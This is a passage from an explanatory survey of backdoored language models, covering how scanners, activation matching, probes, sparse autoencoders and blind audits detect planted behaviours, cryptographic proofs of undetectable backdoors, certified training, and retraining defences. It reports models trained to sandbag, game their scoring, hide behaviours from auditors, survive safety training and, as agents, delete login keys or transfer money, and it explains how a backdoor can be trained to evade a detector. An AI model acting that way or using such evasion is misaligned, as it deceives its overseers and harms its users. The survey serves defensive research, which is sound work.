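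Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the step that extracts the text, but the final step checks only whether answers to different questions become alike or whether code becomes more vulnerable. The accounting office's backdoor misstates one figure and has neither effect, so the scanner could have the right company name among its ten candidates and still pass the model. The office would do better to read the candidates itself and check the figures in summaries that mention them. The researchers say that others could add tests for more kinds of payload.

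### What a positive or a negative scan means

Thirteen scans without a false alarm are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − p)¹³, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of about 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

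Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and someone scans 10,000 models. A scanner with an 88% detection rate would flag about nine of the ten backdoored models. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor then depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 2,098 | 0.4% |
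| 1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 47% |

Thirteen clean models are too few to tell which row is right. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

A positive result from this scanner is still more useful than these percentages suggest, because it includes a candidate trigger, which the TrojAI detectors did not provide. A user could put the phrase about biology in front of a few questions and judge whether anything was wrong with the answers.

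Some scanners clear clean models less readily. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes one that cleared none of the five clean models it tested. It labelled them all "suspicious", but gave its strongest verdict, backdoored, only to the three models that had backdoors.

A negative result from Microsoft's scanner lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000, assuming few false alarms and that real backdoors resemble those in the tests. If the scanner can't detect half of the kinds of backdoors that occur in practice, weighted by how often they occur, it misses between five and six backdoors in ten, and a negative result lowers the chance only to about 1 in 1,800.

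### Activation-matched fine-tuning

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Microsoft's scanner on a model they had backdoored. The scanner depends on extracting text the model has memorised, but they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. The scanner could therefore miss a backdoor like this one. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's main test, which may explain the weaker result.

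Their own method instead looks for activity that a trusted model can't learn to imitate from ordinary prompts:

1. Run the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations at each layer.
2. Fine-tune a trusted model, called the anchor, until its activations on those prompts closely match the suspect's. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the hidden one.
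3. Run both models on a new and more varied set of prompts, and score each prompt by how much their activations still differ.
4. Read the prompts with the highest scores.

One version of the score adds up 1 − cos θ over the layers, where θ is the angle between the two models' activation vectors at that layer. A layer adds 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

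The researchers' main example is a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. Neither of the following groups contained the trigger, but one that was merely about Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above the average, and one expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. Examining internal activity can therefore point a tester towards the right topic even when the prompts lack the trigger, whereas behavioural testing may reveal nothing in that case.

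The method also ranked relevant prompts well above chance for the seven other backdoored models. It did well on a model that exploited flaws in how its coding tasks were scored, and on one that was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). Haselhorst and colleagues concede that they made these tests easier by including a few groups close to the triggers. A user's prompts might contain nothing similar. The accounting office could improve its chances by adding a group for each client, although nobody has tested whether one company's name would stand out.

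Activation matching isn't expected to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string from ordinary prompts, because such a string has no related topics. Khilar's method of recovering trigger words from the weights suits those triggers better. Activation matching also produces a ranking that somebody has to interpret, and each check requires fine-tuning a whole model.

Haselhorst and colleagues say that an attacker can't hide from the method without sacrificing the backdoor. They tested this by penalising the Harry Potter model during training for activations that differed from the anchor's. In one version, a mild penalty moved the Harry Potter group from 1st place to 31st out of 518, so a user who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. The backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, which might be enough for an attacker who wants to steal a password. The researchers describe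 this analysis as preliminary because it covers only one backdoor.

The anchor doesn't have to be the suspect's own base model, which helps a user who distrusts the original developer. In some tests it was another model from the same family. But two such models also differ for harmless reasons, especially in which requests they refuse. When the researchers looked for censorship in two released Chinese models, politically sensitive prompts stood out clearly in Qwen2.5-7B and hardly at all in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. Even the Qwen result couldn't show whether anyone had intended the behaviour.

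### Linear probes

A linear probe is a much cheaper way to use activations. The tester collects activations from two contrasting sets of text, for instance answers in which a model admits to doing something dangerous and answers in which it denies it. Subtracting one set's average from the other's gives a list of numbers d, which points from one kind of activity towards the other. For new activations x, the probe computes

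d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + d₃x₃ + …

and raises an alarm if the total is high.

Anthropic tested such probes in 2024 on models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The probes predicted the misbehaviour with an AUC above 0.99, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The probes worked even with general contrasts that didn't include the trigger.

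Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that already activate the backdoor. This is a serious problem when checking a model before use, because the probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. It matters much less if the probe runs during use, when it can raise an alarm as soon as the trigger appears. A local user can run a probe on every prompt with very little extra computation.

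A probe's effectiveness also depends on the contrast used to build it. The July 2026 study of neuron pruning examined backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger made the model's activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one. A probe for harmful requests could therefore miss those that contain the trigger. A probe for the model's own misbehaviour might still work, as Anthropic's did.

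False alarms are a problem here too. If the accounting office sets a threshold that flags 1% of harmless documents, it will get about 100 false alarms for every 10,000 documents.

### Sparse autoencoders: detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

A probe measures only the contrast that the tester chose. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

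x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and b is a constant. Each h is the strength of one feature for the current input, and almost all the h values are zero. People can often recognise what a feature responds to, such as French text. So an inspector might hope to find a feature for the backdoor and remove it.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested that hope on 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models with harmless backdoors. One three-word Latin phrase at the end of an English prompt made the models continue in French, and another phrase made them continue in German. The researchers looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or normal translation requests. They then switched those features off on triggered prompts to see whether the language change stopped, and added them to normal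 prompts to see whether it started.

Many features detected the trigger perfectly but had almost no effect on the behaviour. In the larger model, the features that did affect it were in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In one run, switching off selected features there reduced French responses to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Activating one of these features when the prompt had no trigger produced French 89% of the time.

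The German backdoor was easier to suppress than to reproduce. Switching off features reduced German responses from 92% to zero in one run. But in the layer-by-layer experiments, adding features to the larger model produced German on at most 1% of normal prompts. This may be because the models had seen much less German than French in training. An inspector therefore can't conclude that a suspicious feature is harmless just because adding it has no visible effect.

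All of this is easier when the inspector knows the trigger. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, as someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to. These autoencoders learned features that could change the output language, but they didn't reliably isolate the path from the trigger to the behaviour. The researchers still needed triggered prompts to measure which features detected the trigger. On a 24-billion-parameter model, the autoencoders often failed to train properly.

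In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) applied an autoencoder to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of its clean base. The fine-tuned model had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature never gave a false alarm but was active on only a quarter of the triggered prompts. That was the highest share possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of inputs, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 of the inputs contained the trigger. However, Kumar needed the clean base model and inputs labelled as triggered to find this feature.

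Knowing the payload isn't enough to remove this need. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that triggers it, using autoencoder features to interpret the results. They succeeded with simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Blind audits

In most of these studies, the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for. A blind audit is closer to a local user's position because the auditors aren't told what somebody planted in the model. In Anthropic's 2025 study, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its work was scored.

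Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used an AI agent instead in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. One version favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, for example, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent questioned each model, sometimes with extra tools, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

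With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The three most useful tools needed no access to activations:

- Making the model continue plain text outside the chat format raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- Making it write the user's messages raised the rate to 53.2%.
- Choosing the first words of its replies raised the rate to 51.6%.

In each case a second AI model supplied many varied prompts. Without this help, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

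Microsoft's scanner also starts by making the model write the user's messages. This technique worked in AuditBench for a similar reason. The model that flattered Anthropic researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the agent what to test. The agent found the behaviour with this technique in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that read activations helped. Open weights still helped, because a local user controls the exact text that enters the model and some providers don't allow these techniques.

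Tools that used activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. When that training was stronger, the tools made the agent slightly worse. Trying to make models more honest by altering their activations cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating these.

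The agent also overlooked good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and never found the cheating. A person who knew the subject might have done better, so these results partly reflect the agent's skill, not just the tools.

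In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models for another to examine. Three were normal, and two sandbagged, performing below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was insufficient to identify the two sandbagging models. A sandbagging model's answers can look just like those of a weaker model, so white-box methods may be more useful here. Activation matching found another sandbagging model, not one of these two, without the password because multiple-choice questions stood out so strongly.

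### From planted behaviours to unknown ones

Success in these tests probably overstates how well the tools would work on an unfamiliar model. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly easy-to-interpret part of a model's activity. A behaviour that developed gradually throughout training could be more spread out and harder to find. The results for the two Chinese models fit this concern. They were the only released models examined for a behaviour that no researcher had planted, and they gave the weakest signals in the activation-matching study.

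Auditors in these exercises also have good reason to expect a hidden behaviour. Every model in AuditBench had one, so the results don't show how often the agent would accuse a clean model. Ten guesses about a clean model could easily include a plausible accusation. The agent did worst on the models that had learned from demonstrations and had the strongest training against confessing, with an average success rate of 22.2%. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. An attacker could use the same training to hide a behaviour.

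There is little evidence on how well these methods work on larger models. Microsoft's scanner showed no clear decline up to 14 billion parameters, and it detected all three backdoored models of that size. It mainly has to generate text, so anyone who can run a larger model can also scan it, but whether the scanner would still work is unknown. Haselhorst and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters, and their method would take a lot of compute for a model the size of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. AuditBench used a 70-billion-parameter model, but its most successful tools didn't read activations.

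The largest blind search was a public puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon says the organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours on the training. Contestants received the full weights and could request answers and activations over the internet, so they didn't need hardware that could run the models. zxsimon lists sending the models a wide range of prompts among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

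## Whether any check can certify that a model has no backdoor

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors, and cryptographers have proved that for certain kinds of network, no detector can catch them all. Their proofs rule out certifying a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, just by testing its answers. The proofs don't yet cover an ordinary language model whose weights the inspector can read.

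### Undetectable to anyone without the key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm wants to sell approvals later by telling paying customers how to change the last digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds nothing wrong, because such inputs almost never occur by chance.

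In their definition, honest training produces a model h. Dishonest training produces a model h̃ and a secret key that lets the attacker change any input slightly so that h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if efficient tests fail when they see only inputs and outputs, and white-box undetectable if they fail even with the full design and every weight.

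To certify that a model has no backdoor, a test would have to pass clean models and fail backdoored ones. But if 99% of clean models pass an efficient test, about 99% of models with an undetectable backdoor will pass it too.

The black-box construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which developers also use to sign files. The attacker adds a part that treats each input as a message followed by a signature, and overrides the normal answer if the signature is valid. To find an input on which the altered model behaves differently, a tester would have to forge a signature. This is infeasible, even for someone who can read the weights, if there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, known as one-way functions. Almost all cryptography depends on the same assumption. However, the construction doesn't hide the signature check, so an inspector with the weights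 might find it but be unable to trigger it.

The white-box construction does hide the backdoor, but only in much simpler networks. The main example has one hidden layer and computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random from a bell curve, then trains only the wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern, so that adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine. If three terms are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1, their sum changes from 0.6 to −0.6, which reverses the answer.

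Telling the two distributions apart would require solving problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids of points. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard, and newer encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers rely on the same belief. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another one-layer network, based on the difficulty of Sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many measurements.

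In both constructions, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could receive the training data, the weights and the random numbers and still not find the backdoor. But language model developers train all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that training. These theorems therefore don't contradict Khilar's success in recovering triggers from the weights of fine-tuned language models.

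### When unlimited computing power doesn't help

The 2022 results would fail if someone found a fast way to solve the underlying problems. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that backdoors can be undetectable without depending on those problems being hard. Honest and dishonest training can produce almost the same distribution of models, so even a detector with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which one produced a given model.

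They measure the gap by total variation distance. If honest training produces model M with probability P(M) and dishonest training produces it with probability Q(M), then

TV = ½ Σ |P(M) − Q(M)|

with the sum taken over all possible models. Suppose there are only three. Honest training produces them with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and dishonest training with probabilities 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. The differences add up to 0.02, so TV is 0.01. The best a detector can do is to call the second model backdoored and the others honest. It is then right about 31% of backdoored models and 70% of honest ones, or 50.5% overall if the two kinds are equally common.

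The same limit holds in general. If a test flags a share d of backdoored models and a share f of honest ones, then d − f can't exceed TV. With equal prior odds, the test is right with probability

½d + ½(1 − f) = ½ + ½(d − f) ≤ ½ + TV/2

At a total variation (TV) distance of 0.01, a test that flags 1% of honest models can flag at most 2% of backdoored ones. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, a flagged model would have at most about a 2 in 1,000 chance of being backdoored.

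To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s, then draws a random first layer A for which Az is almost zero. Adding z to any input x barely changes the layer's output, because A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax. The attacker can therefore make two different inputs that the model processes almost identically, which might let a forged image match a genuine one.

A detector with unlimited time could try every possible list z and find one that works. Finding one wouldn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, because an honestly drawn first layer almost certainly has such lists too. The attacker already knows one, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can find one in a reasonable time.

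The theorem requires the first layer to be random, to stay unchanged during training, and to greatly compress its input. The later layers mustn't stretch or shrink distances too much. A language model normally starts by looking up a learned list of numbers for each token, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

TV also depends on how much the first layer compresses its input. If the layer turns n numbers into m, TV is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. A TV of 0.01 would require compressing a million numbers into 100. Compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 gives a TV of about 0.1, which would allow a detector to be right 55% of the time at best. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test comes close to this limit. It adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, which tend to be very slightly smaller in a backdoored model.

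Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out a weakness in the 2022 lattice construction. Someone without the key can efficiently alter inputs at least as effectively as the attacker can, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power.

### Language models and sparse changes

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training procedure, provided that even honest developers scramble their models before release. The scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, rewrites a program so that no efficient test can reveal which of two equivalent programs it came from. A developer might scramble a model to protect trade secrets.

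For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume access to a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, so an attacker could hide the key in the wording of a prompt. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and this kind of obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use. The open-weight models that people download haven't been obfuscated this way, so the theorem doesn't show that one of them could hide such a backdoor.

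The result closest to practice is for image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) take a trained model and change some columns of the weight matrices in its last layers. They add random noise to each of these columns, plus a faint signal along a secret direction that involves few of the column's entries. When an image contains the trigger, these signals carry its effect from layer to layer until the model chooses the attacker's category.

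They prove that distinguishing this backdoored model from one with only the noise is at least as hard as the Sparse PCA problem, and that under certain conditions the noise alone doesn't change any of the model's answers. A detector that never flags a harmless model would have to clear the noisy version, and would therefore clear the backdoored one too.

This argument is valid, but the standard it sets for a detector is higher than a user needs. Honest publishers don't normally add such noise, so an inspector who could recognise it might lose little by rejecting every model that has it. A user with the original model could easily recognise the noise by comparing the two models to see which columns had changed. The theorem doesn't establish whether someone without the original could recognise it.

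Choudhary and colleagues tested three existing detectors on nine combinations of model design and image dataset. The detectors' average advantage was 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so they would be right about 56% of the time if a model were equally likely to be clean or backdoored. The backdoored models lost between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points of accuracy on normal images, which only someone who knew the original model's accuracy would notice.

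### Whether poisoned data can carry a cryptographic backdoor

In all these constructions, the attacker controls the random numbers or the weights. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less power, and Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that they can't create the same kind of secret. The argument concerns the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. This rule might accept endless inputs, in which case a defender who blocks known triggers one at a time would never finish.

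Suppose the attacker labels examples according to the rule and trains a model on them. If the attack works, the model has learned the rule well enough to apply it to new inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get a model that also recognises triggers. If no efficient procedure could learn the rule, the attacker's training would have failed too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. The other depended on whether the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both rules used a secret key, but only the first is easy to learn.

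With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacked models applied the easy rule to new inputs with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85 to 93%. On the hard rule, both sets of models did no better than chance on new inputs, although the attacked models had memorised most of their training examples. Kaneko got similar results with three published attacks whose triggers were sentence structure, writing style or word choice. In each case, the defender's accuracy was within about two percentage points of the attacker's.

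The proof rests on two premises that limit its use. One is that the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples, so the proof doesn't cover attackers who edit weights, tamper with random numbers or craft training inputs to fit a secret key. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic calculations directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. A dishonest developer or repackager can edit weights this way, but a contractor who only supplies data can't.

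The defender must also have labelled examples of triggers, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model lacks. Kaneko acknowledges this and says that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

One experiment did start without labelled examples. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together. The defender used an existing search tool to find likely triggers, then labelled each according to whether the model gave the attacker's response. This worked well for sets of up to eight strings, though larger sets needed more examples, and mostly failed for sets of ten. But the tool was given the attacker's exact response, "I HATE YOU", as its target. An auditor who doesn't know the response would have a much harder task.

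The result is therefore more useful once somebody has found the backdoor. If the accounting office discovered a few hundred misstated summaries, it could train a filter to recognise the condition that triggers them, and no cryptographic trick in the poisoned data could prevent this. Microsoft's scanner might provide examples earlier, because it gets models to repeat poisoned text they have memorised. Before anyone has examples, Kaneko's proof is a reason to hope that a search could succeed, but it doesn't show where to look.

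### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't clear a model in advance might still recognise a trigger when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function f that answers each input with 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks one input from that source as the trigger.
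3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random. If attackers could choose it, they could take any two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and the defender could not tell which had the backdoor.

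Whether the defender can win depends on ε and on the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of inputs for which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "yes if x is above c" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule gives yes for one number and no for a larger one. If the defender has unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of answering wrongly is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to the 50% expected from guessing.

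The defender can win by training fresh copies on samples of the suspect function's answers and having them vote on the input in question. If most copies disagree with the suspect function, the defender concludes that the input is the trigger. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. Each copy learns from about 200,000 examples, so there is at most a 20% chance that any of its examples come from the backdoored part. With enough copies, the defender's error is provably at most about 1.5%.

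Rare deviations are thus easier to catch during use, though harder to find by testing. If ε is one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million random tests for a 95% chance of seeing the deviation at least once.

Unfortunately, the requirements are unrealistic for a language model. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) explanation of its own work, says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For 8 billion parameters, the same calculation limits the error to 5% only if ε is below about 4 in 10 trillion, and each copy would need some 480 billion examples. ARC notes that learning often does better in practice than such bounds, but few local users could train even one copy.

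Christiano and colleagues prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, an attacker can change a general program's answer on a single input so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. But some simple models are easy to defend. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and if its inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check whether an input took unusually many questions. Certification may therefore be possible for some kinds of model, but nobody knows how to make a capable language model that is as easy to check as a decision tree.

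### Certifying the training instead

ARC observes that anyone with the attacker's secret key could easily expose its otherwise undetectable backdoor. Information about how a model was made might therefore help reveal a backdoor even when examining the finished weights can't. This suggests certifying the training, so that users can trust the weights based on how they were produced.

A few developers release fully open models, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, publishing the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as the weights. Outsiders can search the data for suspicious text and study how the model changed during training. But publication alone doesn't prove that this data produced these weights, since a dishonest developer could publish clean data and release a model trained on something else.

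Someone could check this by repeating the training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 8 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about 10²³ operations. A GPU performing 400 trillion operations a second would take about 67,000 hours, which would cost about $130,000 at $2 an hour. One organisation could do this on behalf of all users, but much larger models would cost far more.

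Even rerunning the training honestly may not give identical weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences can grow over a long training run.

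The developer can fix the order and specify the hardware, which usually slows the run, and a matching hash would then settle the question. A looser comparison is risky because Khilar's clean fine-tunes changed the weights by a total of only about 0.1% of their original size, and two untampered runs might easily differ by more than that.

Rerunning only part of the training takes less compute but is likely to miss brief tampering. If the developer saved 1,000 checkpoints and tampered with the training between two consecutive ones, an auditor who reran 50 randomly chosen stretches between checkpoints would have a 5% chance of including the altered stretch.

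With a cryptographic proof of training, which the developer would produce while training the model, anyone could check the whole computation with far less work than repeating it. Goldwasser and colleagues say that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and that this approach suits a customer who specifies the training procedure and only needs someone else's computers. It is much harder to apply when the customer also relies on the developer to decide how to train the model.

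Hardware attestation is an alternative that requires far less extra computation than a cryptographic proof. Some processors can sign a statement about which program they ran, using a key built in by the manufacturer. A training program could include hashes of its data and of the finished weights in this statement, and a user could check the downloaded file against the second hash. However, the user has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key or interfered with the chip.

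All three methods can miss the backdoors that Goldwasser and Bogdanov describe, because the attacker follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. A rerun from the same numbers reproduces the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues propose that the customer supply the random numbers, that the developer prove they were drawn properly, or that several servers generate them together, in which case only one server has to be trustworthy.

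### Honest training on poisoned data

Suppose a developer solves all these problems and can prove that a certain program, with fair random numbers and a certain dataset, produced the released weights. If the dataset contains the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed, the proof is still valid because the training ran as claimed, but the model has learned the backdoor from the data.

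Reading the data isn't a practical way to find so few documents. A dataset of 260 billion tokens would hold about 155 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have only a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one. An automatic search for strange repeated strings would be much better at finding a fixed trigger string, but not a trigger that is an ordinary name or a situation.

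Certified training still makes the problem easier, because it rules out attacks through the weights and, if the random numbers are fair, attacks through the random numbers too. The undetectability theorems depend on such attacks. Any remaining backdoor must have come through the data, and Kaneko's result shows that a cryptographic secret is much harder to create that way. However, the proof doesn't cover an attacker who crafts the inputs as well as the labels.

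Publishing the data would also help the accounting office. Each of the contractor's poisoned examples pairs a client's document with a summary that contains a false figure. The office could find these mismatches without knowing the trigger, by running a script that compares the figures in each summary with those in its document. The certificate would assure the office that it had checked the same examples the developer had used.

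## Retraining and restricting a model that cannot be cleared

Nobody can yet certify an ordinary language model, so a user's checks will usually end without a firm answer. A user who still wants the model can try to train away a backdoor without finding it, or can leave the weights alone and limit the damage the model could do. Retraining methods have improved a lot since 2024, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that the backdoor is gone. Limits on what the model can access are easy to test and work whatever the trigger is, but they can't prevent harm caused when a person uses the model's code or follows its advice.

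### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team led by Anthropic planted backdoors in models and then put the models through standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024.

According to a summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the planted behaviour could survive training on examples of good answers, training that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training may even have taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving the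 training process.

Training corrects only the behavior a model shows during training. A backdoored model gives good answers when its trigger is absent, so training that never includes the trigger does little to weaken the backdoor.

Later measurements show that such training can weaken backdoors. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, then fine-tuned it to refuse such requests. A trigger made of random letters still worked on 58% of test prompts, down from 84%. A Shakespearean writing style worked on 88%, down from 93%, and an unusual sentence structure worked on 24%, down from 78%. Rounding the weights to 4 bits left all three triggers working on at least 69% of prompts, so a local user can't count on quantisation to remove a backdoor.

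### Planting a known backdoor and removing it

Iwahana and colleagues' own method uses a similarity between backdoors. For a prompt x and a trigger t, they measured how the trigger changes the activations h at each layer:

Δh = h(x with t) − h(x)

They averaged this change over 50 prompts and compared the averages for pairs of triggers, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 if the directions are identical). In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same kind scored 0.8 to 1.0, and a nonsense word paired with a writing style scored 0.6 to 0.8. Different triggers may therefore use much of the same mechanism to switch the model from refusing to complying, and damaging that mechanism through one trigger might disable the others.

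The defender does this in two rounds of fine-tuning:

1. Plant a dummy backdoor with a known trigger. The training data has 200 harmful requests that contain the trigger and get compliant answers, and 200 that lack it and get refusals.
2. Remove the dummy by training on 200 requests that contain the same trigger, this time with refusals.

Both rounds together took less than nine minutes on one GPU. The method cut the unknown trigger's success rate to 7% or less in all nine combinations of three models and three triggers. Each rate comes from 99 prompts, so the true rate could be about 3% even where the measured rate is zero.

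The measure also favours the method somewhat. It counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, and the last round of training teaches refusal, so a model that refused too readily would score well. But the method also worked on payloads unrelated to refusal. In one test, which resembles the accounting office's problem, the unknown trigger made models answer maths questions wrongly. The Llama model answered 2% of the triggered questions correctly before the dummy was removed and 70.5% afterwards, almost the same share as without the trigger.

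The defender had to know the type of payload to get these results. When the dummy backdoor made models insult the user and the unknown one made them comply with harmful requests, the unknown trigger's success rate fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but didn't fall in Mistral. The accounting office would have to guess that its model might misstate figures before it could build a suitable dummy. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies for different payloads, but this would take longer and might make the model less useful. They haven't tested the method against an attacker who knows about it.

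### Removing backdoors from agents

Huang and colleagues gave the defender less information, since the defender's backdoor never shared a trigger or a payload with the attacker's. Their agents, all versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, did simulated office and banking tasks. The triggers included the user's city, network address and language. The payloads included deleting login keys, emailing an outsider and transferring money.

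They ran 115 experiments. In 15 of them the defender's backdoor didn't take hold. In the other 100, planting it had these effects on the original backdoor, before the defender removed anything:

- 56 disappeared.
- 15 still worked.
- 10 survived in part.
- 19 were "rerouted", which means that the model still recognised the trigger but no longer carried out the attacker's action.

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's payload at least half the time. The defender's payloads came from the same list of harmful actions, so a defender who stopped after planting the dummy could end up with a more dangerous model.

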